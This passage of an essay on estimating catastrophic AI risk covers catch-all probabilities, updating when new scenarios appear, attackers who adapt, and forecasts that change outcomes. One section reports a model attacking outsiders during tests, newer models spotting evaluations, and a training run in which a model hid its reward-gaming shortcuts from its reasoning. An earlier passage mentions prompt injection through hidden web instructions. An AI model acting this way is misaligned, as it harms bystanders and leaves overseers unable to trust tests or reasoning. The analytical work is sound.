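The model depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it, which an agency can nearly achieve by keeping a good register. The second is that events occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since one newly discovered weakness can lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. They argue that speculation improves the estimates anyway. This seems right for expected losses, which can be summed even when events are linked. But the ministry wants the probability that at least one million-death event will occur, so its analyst still has to fit each story into the partition.

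### Letting people play the parts

An author who controls every character may never think of a move that a real opponent would make. In a role-play exercise, a different person plays each character. In Intelligence Rising, for example, a game about a race to develop advanced AI, players act for governments and companies, and facilitators decide the effects of their moves. A losing player might break a treaty or release an unsafe system, and the others have to respond to a situation that nobody planned.

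Role-play can also be narrower. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND study in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That finding is a poor guide to today's far more capable systems, but researchers could repeat the exercise with each new generation.

Role-play is better for finding scenarios than for estimating their probability, because the share of games that end a certain way doesn't measure how likely that ending is in the real world. If 12 of 20 games end in war, that may be because the rules reward aggression or the players find negotiation dull. Carpenter and colleagues' framework lets different groups do the two tasks, since the "writers" can be a group that plays a war game and then passes its story to the underwriters.

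### A possibility with no place in the model

Suppose the ministry runs a week of these exercises, and one team comes up with a famine scenario. Chemists ask an AI system for a cheap pesticide, and it designs one that meets all their requirements. Farmers worldwide adopt the pesticide within two years, but it slowly kills the soil fungi that wheat depends on, and the harvest fails. Nobody meant any harm, and the AI system neither disobeyed nor malfunctioned, so the famine belongs in the catch-all. The analyst wants to list it separately and needs a probability for it.

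Bayes' theorem can't add a scenario that nobody had thought of, because it revises only the probabilities of possibilities already in the model. A possibility outside the model in effect has a probability of zero, and updating on evidence can't raise it.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector. She believes that 1% of dishes from a careful kitchen contain salmonella, compared with 20% from a careless one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. If she started with equal probabilities, Bayes' theorem now makes carelessness 3.2 million times as likely as care (0.2⁵ / 0.01⁵). But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives in a row only about once in 3,000 tries, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated and always turn positive. If she had given this explanation a probability of 0.1% at the start,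 it would now be at 86%. Because she never included it, its probability stays at zero however many dishes she tests.

Their solution, *open-minded Bayesianism*, includes a catch-all from the start and adds a second rule for new ideas. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the inspector splits the catch-all into that hypothesis and a new catch-all, and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. The philosopher John Earman had objected to an earlier version of this idea because later theories must get smaller and smaller probabilities if each new theory takes its share from a fixed reserve. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by giving the catch-all a set of possible probabilities instead of a single number.

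Under standard conditions, ordinary Bayesians whose list includes the true hypothesis will approach it as evidence accumulates. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that open-minded Bayesians, who can add new hypotheses as they go, lose this guarantee because people can keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to past data. The paper suggests giving a new hypothesis no credit for evidence that was already in. That is a useful warning for the ministry, since anyone can invent a story that fits last year's incidents perfectly. But it seems too strict for the inspector, who has good reason to blame her strips and can settle the matter by testing a dish she knows is clean.

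Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, ask how anyone could form a concept of all the other ways the world might be. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that catch-alls are not defective and that standard Bayesianism is well suited to new possibilities. The ministry can leave this dispute open because its catch-all is much narrower, and the panel could recognise an event that belongs in it even if nobody had imagined that event.

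### Keeping the old ratios

The rule about ratios also has a history in economics, where Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed it for people who become aware of new possibilities. Ordinary updating rules possibilities out and scales up the rest. Reverse Bayesianism adds a possibility and scales the others down. If P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it, then for any two mutually exclusive possibilities A and B that were already on the list,

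P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

The reasoning is that becoming aware of a third possibility usually gives no reason to favour A over B. In later work, Karni and Vierø say that two things stay intact: people's attitudes to risk and their beliefs about the relative likelihood of the original events.

The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new item gets. In the table, the ministry's experts judge the famine's probability to be either 0.004 or 0.010. All the figures are illustrative.

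| Category | Before | Famine at 0.004, taken from the catch-all | Famine at 0.010, with room made for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such event | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.9405 |
| Deliberate use | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0198 |
| Loss of control | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.01485 |
| Malfunction | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00495 |
| Pesticide famine | – | 0.004 | 0.0100 |
| Catch-all | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.0099 |
| *Chance of a million-death event* | *0.050* | *0.050* | *0.0595* |

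The famine's probability of 0.004 fits within the catch-all, the probability reserved for unconceived events. The analyst therefore moves 0.004 from the catch-all to the famine and leaves every other probability unchanged.

The famine's probability of 0.010 is twice what was reserved for all unconceived events, so the reserve must have been too small. Adding the famine would raise the total to 1.010, so the analyst multiplies the probability of every old item by 0.99, which brings the total back to 1. Nearly all of the 0.010 comes from "no such event", which held 95% of the probability, and the chance of a million-death event rises by almost a fifth.

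### When the ratios should change

A new possibility can also change how people interpret evidence they already have. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees their partner entering their best friend's house after claiming to be working late that evening. An affair seems much more likely than an innocent friendship. Then somebody points out that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. Once the person is aware of this explanation, the probability of an affair should fall relative to that of friendship.

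The same could happen to the ministry. Suppose the analyst's estimate for loss of control rests partly on an incident in which an AI system deleted a company's backups, although nobody there had asked it to. A colleague then suggests that an outsider might have hidden instructions in a web page the system was reading. If the analyst had never considered this, the incident becomes weaker evidence for loss of control and stronger evidence for deliberate use of AI to do harm. The first estimate might fall from 0.015 to 0.013 and the second rise from 0.020 to 0.022, without any new incident.

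Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule can dictate how beliefs should change after such a discovery. They keep a restricted version of reverse Bayesianism, in which the ratio between A and B stays fixed if certain conditions hold, including that the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them. They admit that this rule follows logically from its own conditions, but it still gives the analyst something to check for each pair of items. For example, the pesticide famine has no bearing on whether terrorists are more dangerous than disobedient AI systems, so the ratio between those two can stay the same.

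Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a different problem, using two cases with the same formal structure:

- A guest is staying in a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord. Someone is singing in the shower, and the guest thinks it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be a second tenant. Bob and the landlord should stay equally likely, so it is now more likely than before that the singer is a tenant.
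- Someone is about to toss a fair coin and assumes that the tails side shows a lion. Then they realise that some coins have Stonehenge on that side. Heads and tails should stay equally likely, so it is now less likely than before that the coin will show a lion.

In both cases, a possibility that seemed to have one version turns out to have two. But the guest should keep the odds between the two people and change those between landlord and tenant, while the person with the coin should keep the odds between heads and tails and change those between heads and a lion. No rule based only on the old probabilities can give both answers. Mahtani argues that the difference comes from people's existing attitudes towards the possibility they weren't consciously considering.

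The ministry faces the same choice if the famine is given a probability of 0.010. Multiplying every old probability by 0.99 treats the famine like the second tenant, because the total danger grows. If the analyst treats it like Stonehenge, the chance of a million-death event stays at 0.050 and the other causes share the remaining 0.040. Deliberate use then falls to 0.016, loss of control to 0.012, malfunction to 0.004 and the catch-all to 0.008.

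The right choice depends on how the experts arrived at the 0.050. If they based it on how often any cause has killed a million people within a year, naming one more cause gives them little reason to raise it. If they thought through the causes one by one, they left this one out and should raise the total. The ministry's experts did some of both, so the analyst should ask them for the total again. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson from Mahtani's cases, that people have to work out how their set of possibilities has changed before they extend their beliefs to the new set.

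### Does a discovery shrink the catch-all?

Assigning 0.004 to the famine leaves only 0.001 for all the scenarios nobody has thought of yet. That seems too little when a single week of searching turned up a scenario four times as likely as all of those combined, although there is now one fewer left to find.

A small calculation shows how these two effects compare. Suppose that before the search, the analyst saw a 90% chance that the list lacked just one scenario, with a probability of 0.004, and a 10% chance that it lacked several, with a combined probability of 0.014. The average is 0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.005, which is the size of the reserve. The search has a 10% chance of finding a scenario with a probability of 0.004 if only one is missing, and a 90% chance if several are.

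| | The search finds a scenario | The search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 18% | 82% |
| Chance that the list lacked several scenarios, given this result | 50% | 1% |
| Probability of the scenario found | 0.004 | – |
| Probability of events still unconceived | 0.005 | 0.0041 |

After the discovery, the reserve is as large as before, because the evidence that the list was poor cancels out the effect of having one fewer scenario to find. The reserve would have shrunk if the analyst had started with more confidence in the list, and could have grown if the analyst had started with less. Steele and Stefánsson suggest judging this from experience, since people who have missed important possibilities in new or complicated situations should expect to miss more in similar ones. Advanced AI is both new and complicated, so refilling the reserve seems wiser than letting each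 discovery use it up. Carpenter and colleagues warn that an analyst who has done many rounds may instead grow overconfident and underestimate what nobody has imagined yet.

The estimates in the table also average out to the original reserve of 0.005. The famine and the refilled reserve add up to 0.009, and weighting the two results by their probabilities gives 0.18 × 0.009 + 0.82 × 0.0041 ≈ 0.005. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a general principle of this kind, that people who expect to become aware of new possibilities should have probabilities that match the average of those they expect to have afterwards. By this principle, if search after search raises the estimate of total danger, the reserve was too small from the start, and the analyst should raise it now instead of waiting for the next discovery.

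It also matters who found the scenario. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses the objection that someone may reveal a new possibility for strategic reasons. For example, a pesticide company has an incentive to give a vivid description of a famine that a rival's product could cause. The danger may still be real, but the analyst should get its probability from people with no financial stake in it.

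### Keeping old forecasts comparable

If the analyst adds the famine at 0.004 and refills the reserve, the catch-all returns to 0.010, its value before the search, but it no longer covers the same events. Anyone who compared the two numbers would conclude that nothing had changed. The catch-all in Yudkowsky's market had the same problem.

The analyst can prevent this by publishing every list as a numbered version, with a date and full definitions, and never editing an old one. Each new version should record where its items came from. The famine scenario was part of version 1's catch-all, so a reader can compare the two versions by adding it back, which gives 0.004 + 0.010 = 0.014 in version 2, compared with 0.010 in version 1.

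A log of the reasons for each change is just as important. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that beliefs after a discovery can reflect both the wider set of possibilities and ordinary evidence that arrived with it. The passing of time also changes a forecast with a fixed deadline. If the danger were spread evenly over the nine years to 2036, a year without an event would remove about a ninth of it:

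| Entry in the log | Change | Chance of a million-death event |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 0.050 |
| The famine becomes a separate item | 0 | 0.050 |
| The analyst refills the reserve | +0.004 | 0.054 |
| A year passes without an event | −0.006 | 0.048 |

The analyst now thinks each remaining year is more dangerous than version 1 implied. Without the log, the ministry's officials might see the fall from 0.050 to 0.048 and credit their safeguards.

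Whoever later scores the forecasts should judge each one by the scenario list it used. If the pesticide famine happens in 2031, the scorer should use the 0.010 that version 1 assigned to its catch-all category and the 0.004 that version 2 assigned to the famine itself. Scoring version 1 as if it had assigned the famine zero would be unfair, because its catch-all covered the event. To compare the two versions, the scorer should merge the famine back into version 2's catch-all and score both on the old categories.

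Scenarios should also stay in the register after they stop looking plausible. If field trials show that the pesticide is harmless to soil fungi, the analyst can lower the famine's probability almost to zero and record why. A later team with the same idea will then find the trials instead of starting again.

Moving a boundary between old categories is harder to handle than adding an item. Suppose the ministry decides to count recklessness as intention, so that extortionists who shut down a water supply without expecting deaths now fall under deliberate use. The analyst had recorded that case separately within the catch-all, at 0.001, and can move it. Without that separate record, the analyst could not use arithmetic to convert the old forecasts into the new categories, and would have to ask the same experts to fill in both versions once, on the same day, so that any difference between their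 answers came from the definitions and not from the news.

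## When AI systems and people choose which scenario happens

Numbered versions keep the ministry's forecasts comparable, but each version still gives every scenario a single probability. The ministry is about to spend money to change those probabilities, and some of the people and AI systems it worries about will respond to what it does. An *adaptive actor* is a person, organisation or AI system that changes its behaviour in response to defences or forecasts. Such an actor can make a forecast badly wrong even if every probability was right when the analyst wrote it.

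### A column for each policy

The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes the states of the world in a theory like Savage's as contingencies beyond the person's control. Without that condition, it's easy to choose badly. Suppose a cyclist lists two states, "a thief takes my bicycle" and "no thief takes it". In either state she is slightly better off without a heavy lock to carry, so she leaves the lock at home. Her mistake is ignoring the lock's effect on which state occurs. If thieves take 20% of unlocked bicycles and 2% of locked ones, the average loss on a £300 bicycle is £60 without the lock and £6 with it.

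The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dealt with this in the 1960s by giving each state a probability *given* each act. The value of an act A is then

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ given A) × U(Sᵢ and A)

where U measures how good or bad it is to have done A in state Sᵢ.

A million-death event is like the theft because the ministry's spending affects whether it happens, so the analyst needs a column of probabilities for each policy. In the table, the probabilities from version 1 of the list are for an even split of the budget, and the other columns are for policies that put most of the money into one programme. The numbers are illustrative and are given as futures out of 1,000.

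| Category | Even split | Epidemics | Power and water | Supervising developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such event | 950 | 952 | 955 | 957 |
| Deliberate use | 20 | 16 | 21 | 19 |
| Loss of control | 15 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Malfunction | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Catch-all | 10 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| *Million-death events* | *50* | *48* | *45* | *43* |

Each column is a partition of its own, so each adds up to 1,000.

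In "the probability of an attack given vaccines", "given" has to mean "as a result of". Governments often buy vaccines after their intelligence services warn of an attack, so attacks may be more common in years when vaccine stocks are large. An analyst who estimated the probability directly from that record would conclude that stockpiling vaccines makes attacks more likely. Jeffrey's formula doesn't prevent this mistake by itself.

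Another solution keeps Savage's condition but describes the states differently. For example, the truth of "This thief takes bicycles only if they are unlocked" does not depend on whether the cyclist uses a lock. An analyst can likewise describe terrorists by what they would do under each policy.

### An actor who switches routes

Suppose a group wants to use AI to kill a million people and has two routes. The first would succeed with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Going by smaller attacks in the past, the analyst assumes that such groups choose the first route 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The chance of success is then

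0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

The ministry pays for a defence that cuts the first route's chance of success to 0.1. If the probabilities of the group taking each route stay at 70% and 30%, the total falls to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19, and the defence seems to remove almost two-thirds of the danger. But a group that finds out about the defence can take the second route and succeed with probability 0.4. The last column of the table adds an unlisted route with a 0.5 chance of success, which the group knows about and the analyst doesn't.

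| What the ministry defends | Group keeps to 70% and 30% | Group picks the better listed route | Group also knows an unlisted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The first route | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both routes, down to 0.1 each | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A group that is free to choose would take the first route if nothing were defended, so the danger before any defence was 0.60. The first defence lowers the danger by 0.20 if the group knows only the listed routes, and by 0.10 if it also knows the unlisted one. The analyst's fixed percentages gave a reduction of 0.35. If the group knows the unlisted route, defending the second route as well doesn't lower the danger any further.

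The list also covers far less of the risk than before, although nobody has edited it. Before the ministry spent anything, every successful attack would have used a listed route. After the first defence, any group that knows the unlisted route would use only that one, so closing the named routes has moved the risk into the catch-all category for routes.

In the ministry's partition, such an attack would still count as deliberate use, because that category covers every method. The shift would appear only in the finer list of 12 cells, where some probability might move from disease to "anything else".

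Switching can also change which budget looks best. The even split had 20 deliberate-use events, and the epidemic plan seemed to prevent four of them. If the groups in three of those four futures attacked the power supply instead, deliberate use under the epidemic plan would rise from 16 to 19. That would bring the plan's total to 51, which is worse than the even split.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

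American risk analysts argued about this problem after the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism. In 2008, the US National Research Council criticised the assessment for treating terrorists' decisions as chance events, as an engineer would treat a pump failure. Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended the approach in 2010, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. Their formula for risk multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences.

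Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with small examples in which this kind of analysis leads to bad decisions. Some depend on the attacker reading the analysis, so they concern the effects of publishing forecasts. The most useful example works even if the analysis stays secret.

An attacker has the resources to carry out one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 under one plan, or to 200,000 under either plan. In an ordinary analysis, the defender expects B because it is more likely to work, and defends only against B.

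The attacker, however, may do some research before choosing. The table shows how the probabilities and the expected deaths depend on what that research can reveal:

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Expected deaths, defending B | Expected deaths, defending both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1.00 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.40 | 0.60 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
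| Whether each plan will work (choosing A if both will) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the middle row, the attacker uses B if the research shows that it will work and otherwise tries A. Defending against both plans then saves 36,000 more lives than defending against B alone, even though the defender knows only what they knew in the first row. Research that couldn't change the attacker's choice would make no difference. For example, if it could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80% and A's to 25% or 35%, B would always be the better plan, and the defender should still concentrate on B.

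Brown and Cox consider the last row the least risky because it is the only one where the attacker sometimes gives up. That seems wrong, because the attacker gives up only on attacks that would have failed. An attack succeeds 72% of the time in the last row, compared with 60% in the first, and expected deaths are also higher in the last row under either defence.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose the chance changes from day to day and is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. A group that attacks as soon as the chance is at least 0.5 succeeds 75% of the time and waits an average of two days, while one that holds out for 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time and waits an average of ten. An expert therefore can't estimate "the probability of success, given an attack" without assuming something about how patient the attacker is.

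Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in a second article, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. This is true, but they can take account of their uncertainty about it. An analyst who gave the three rows of the table equal weight would expect 194,000 deaths if only B is defended and 136,000 if both are, and would choose correctly on that evidence. Ezell's general principle still holds, because these probabilities are based on what the analyst knows. The mistake is to settle on one probability for each attack before considering what the attacker might learn and how they might respond to each defence.

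### Predicting the attacker's choice

*Adversarial risk analysis*, which David Ríos Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, is a systematic way to estimate those responses. In outline, the defender works through five steps:

1. List the possible defences, and note that comparing them requires the probability of each attack given each defence.
2. Describe the decision from the attacker's side, including the available attacks, the attacker's aims and the attacker's beliefs about what would work.
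3. Assign probabilities to those aims and beliefs, because the defender doesn't know them.
4. Draw many imaginary attackers from those probabilities, work out what each would do against each defence, and count the results.
5. Use the counts as the missing probabilities and choose the defence with the best expected result.

Standard game theory usually looks for an equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, and assumes that the two sides know a good deal about each other's aims. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the defender's view of the attacker. But the attacker may be thinking about the defender, who is thinking about the attacker, and so on, so the analyst has to judge how many rounds of this reasoning to include.

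The ministry's analyst could use this method on the two routes. Suppose the fourth step produces 100 imaginary groups, all of which would take the first route if nobody defended it:

| Type of group | Number | Route after the ministry defends the first | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skills for the first route only | 30 | First | 0.1 |
| Can use either listed route | 50 | Second | 0.4 |
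| Also knows the unlisted route | 20 | Unlisted | 0.5 |

The average chance of success is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.33. That is above the 0.19 from fixed percentages and below the 0.50 for a group that can use any route.

These types satisfy Savage's condition, at least in the short run, because the defence changes what a group does but not which type it is. The numbers in the last row are the least reliable, since the analyst has to guess how many groups know a route that nobody at the ministry has thought of.

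### Attackers have limits and habits

The 30 groups that stay with the first route reflect a common objection to the argument about switching, which is that real groups have limited money, equipment and training, and many prefer methods that have worked before. Someone who knows how to make bombs doesn't learn microbiology because the police have started guarding railway stations. A model in which every group can switch freely will therefore overstate the danger that remains after a defence is put in place.

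Past behaviour is a poor guide to when habits will change. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of an American military system for forecasting political crises. Simple models that relied on the recent past came close to the system's targets, which included 80% accuracy. But a model that uses only past values of what it's predicting will, by definition, miss the start and end of every conflict.

AI may also weaken the limits. Jackson and colleagues expect AI abilities to improve together, so a system that makes one route easier may also make the alternatives easier. If AI help gave 20 of the 30 single-route groups the skills for the second route, the average chance of success after the defence would rise from 0.33 to 0.39. Estimates of how often groups switch would then be too low if they were based on the groups' habits before they had that help.

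### AI systems that recognise a test

An AI system can be an adaptive actor too. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of its runs.

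The models' written reasoning suggests they held back for different reasons. Five of them mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. Mythos 5 and two others mainly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that these three might attack more often where attacking is easier. These three models resemble the groups that switch routes, because an obstacle on one route gives them no reason to avoid another.

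Later Anthropic models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them. Mythos 5 had considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say with confidence that the newer models are better aligned, because these models may just be better at recognising a test.

Whether a dangerous model can recognise a test matters a great deal when estimating the risk of loss of control. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and assumes that a safe model would always pass a certain test. If a dangerous model would pass 30% of the time, a pass lowers the analyst's estimate to about 7%. If a dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 19%.

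Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in ordinary use, because it thinks nothing around it is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32% could be too high.

To correct for awareness, the analyst would need to know how much it changes a model's behaviour, which developers don't always publish. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

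Training can make the evidence worse even if a model never detects a test. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well on a task without really doing it) also affected the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

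If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned ones would have reported progress. This was one small run, but mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

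In the fault tree for loss of control, the analyst put the chance that nobody notices a dangerous system at 0.20. Tests of systems that openly describe their misbehaviour can't support that number for systems that have learned not to. Jackson and colleagues warn that using AI models as forecasters is circular, because the forecaster may share the design of the systems it is assessing. They also worry that more capable models' estimates could become biased in ways that are hard to detect, so the ministry should keep asking human experts as well.

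### Models that can include a response

Many risk analysts use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes. Multiplying the entries that match a complete scenario gives that scenario's probability. Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network can't directly represent a feedback loop, where a variable affects its own causes.

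Suppose there are two routes. The ministry has a 90% chance of defending the route terrorists are using, and terrorists have a 90% chance of avoiding the route the ministry is defending. If both rules applied at the same moment, the defended route would be the one under attack in 90% of cases by the first rule and 10% by the second, so no set of probabilities can satisfy both. Multiplying the two tables anyway gives each of the four combinations of attack and defence a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and these add up to 0.36 instead of 1.

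A *time-indexed network* avoids the contradiction by giving each year its own copy of the variables. This year's attack affects next year's defence, which affects next year's attack, so the arrows never form a loop. If terrorists use the first route in the first year, the same two rules give an 18% chance that they use it in the second year, 70% in the third and 37% in the fourth. The long-run average of 50% would be a poor forecast for any of these years.

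Adding responses over time to the network gives the analyst many more probabilities to estimate and makes the results more uncertain. Even without them, a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. An analyst could instead keep a static model and update it often, but workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that the field lacks the resources to keep up with new risks.

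A *game tree* shows the players' possible moves in order and what each player knows at each point. The analyst works backward from the endings to find each player's best move. The method suits a contest with one identifiable opponent and a few moves, such as the choice between plans A and B. With five options at every move, there are 625 sequences after four moves and almost ten million after ten.

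*Agent-based simulation* is better when there are many actors and no single opponent. The analyst writes rules for how simulated people, companies or AI systems respond to one another, then runs the simulation thousands of times. It could model how cheating spreads through Vaid's networks of AI agents, for example. But as with war games, the share of runs that end in disaster isn't the probability of disaster in the real world.

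When nobody can justify probabilities for an attacker's choices, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In their example, the worst result is 342,000 expected deaths if the defender protects only B and 144,000 if the defender protects both, so the defender should protect both. This rule doesn't require guessing which research the attacker can do, but it can be too cautious because a very unlikely possibility may determine the decision.

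A worst case also covers only the routes on the analyst's list. After the ministry defends the first of its two listed routes, the worst case on the list is a 0.40 chance of success, but a group that takes the unlisted route has a 0.50 chance. To get an upper bound, the analyst would need a guarantee that holds whichever route an attacker takes. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with some firm guarantees about unacceptable events. They argue that today's AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees of this kind.

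The ministry's analyst can use a different method for each category. For malfunctions, which nobody chooses, one fixed probability for each policy is enough. For deliberate use, the analyst applies adversarial risk analysis and reports the worst case beside the average. For loss of control, the analyst keeps the working figure of 0.015 even if a new model passes its tests, unless the developer can show that the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

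## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

People can respond to the ministry's forecasts as well as to its defences. Suppose the analyst publishes a 5% chance of a million-death event. Developers might add safeguards, or a rival government might conclude that AI is a decisive weapon and speed up its own AI development. Either response changes the probability, so a forecast that was correct before publication can become wrong afterwards. A *performative forecast* is one whose publication or use changes the probability of what it forecasts.

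### A number that stays right after publication

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) named the best-known kind of forecast that changes what it forecasts. In Merton's parable, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) quotes his definition, in which "a false definition of the situation" leads people to act in ways that make it true. A *self-defeating* forecast leads people to act in ways that make it false. For example, if a radio station predicts a traffic jam, enough drivers may take another road to prevent it.

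A probability can have these effects without being false at the start, so it is simpler to classify forecasts by the direction of their effect. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing a higher probability makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if doing so makes the event less likely.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that self-defeating forecasts make accurate economic prediction generally impossible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the reply to two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and one by Herbert Simon, which proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be right.

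Let r(p) be the true probability after someone publishes the forecast p. The proof assumes that r(p) changes without jumps as p changes. Since r(0) can't be below 0 and r(1) can't be above 1, r(p) must equal p for at least one p from 0 to 1. Such a p is called a *fixed point*, and anyone who publishes it will be right.

Suppose the ministry's 0.05 is the probability if the analyst keeps the forecast secret, and each percentage point in the published number prompts precautions that remove half a point of danger. Then

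r(p) = 0.05 − 0.5p

until the danger reaches zero at p = 0.10. Like the ministry's other numbers, these are illustrative. Publishing 0.05 lowers the true probability to 0.025. If the analyst corrects the forecast to 0.025, people relax a little and the true probability rises to 0.0375. The fixed point is 0.05 / 1.5, or about 0.033.

The table shows the corrections for this reaction and for a stronger one, r(p) = 0.05 − 1.5p, in which each percentage point added to the published forecast lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points.

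| Round | Mild reaction: published | Mild reaction: true | Strong reaction: published | Strong reaction: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | 0.0031 |
| 4 | 0.0313 | 0.0344 | 0.0031 | 0.0453 |
| 5 | 0.0344 | 0.0328 | 0.0453 | 0 |

Each correction halves the distance to the fixed point under the mild reaction but multiplies it by 1.5 under the strong one. With the strong reaction, the forecast therefore moves away from its fixed point of 0.020, even though it started close, and after the fifth round it alternates between 0 and 0.05 forever. Correction diverges whenever the reaction is steeper than one-for-one, but the fixed point still exists. The analyst can reach it by moving only halfway to the new number each time, which gives 0.0188 and then 0.0203.

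Nobody could observe the true probability of a one-off catastrophe after each report, so the analyst has to ask experts how people would react to different forecasts and make the corrections before publishing a single report.

A purely self-defeating reaction allows only one fixed point, but a self-fulfilling one can allow several. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing as long as the published figure is 10% or lower. Above that, depositors withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises linearly until it reaches 99% at a published figure of 50%, then stays at 99% for higher figures. Three published figures would then be correct: 2%, about 16% and 99%. The middle one is unstable, because publishing 17% leads to a 19% chance of failure, and correcting the figure to 19% raises the chance further. A forecaster who publishes either 2% or 99% will be right, but the choice between them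 largely determines whether the bank survives.

The 1954 results don't cover reactions that change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the government imposes strict controls if the published number is above 4%, which cuts the danger to 2%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 5%. Then no single number is right. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can handle such jumps by choosing at random among forecasts. Here, publishing 4% two-thirds of the time and slightly more the rest of the time gives an average danger of ⅔ × 5% + ⅓ × 2% = 4%, which matches the average forecast. This could work for a bank that rates thousands of borrowers, because the error shrinks as forecasts accumulate, but it doesn't help a ministry that publishes one number about one catastrophe.

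### Why accuracy can reward steering

Computer scientists took up the problem in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In one of their examples, a lender judges a customer risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes attempts to fool a model in the field, so the same mathematics covers an attacker who changes plans after reading a forecast.

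Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for a forecaster:

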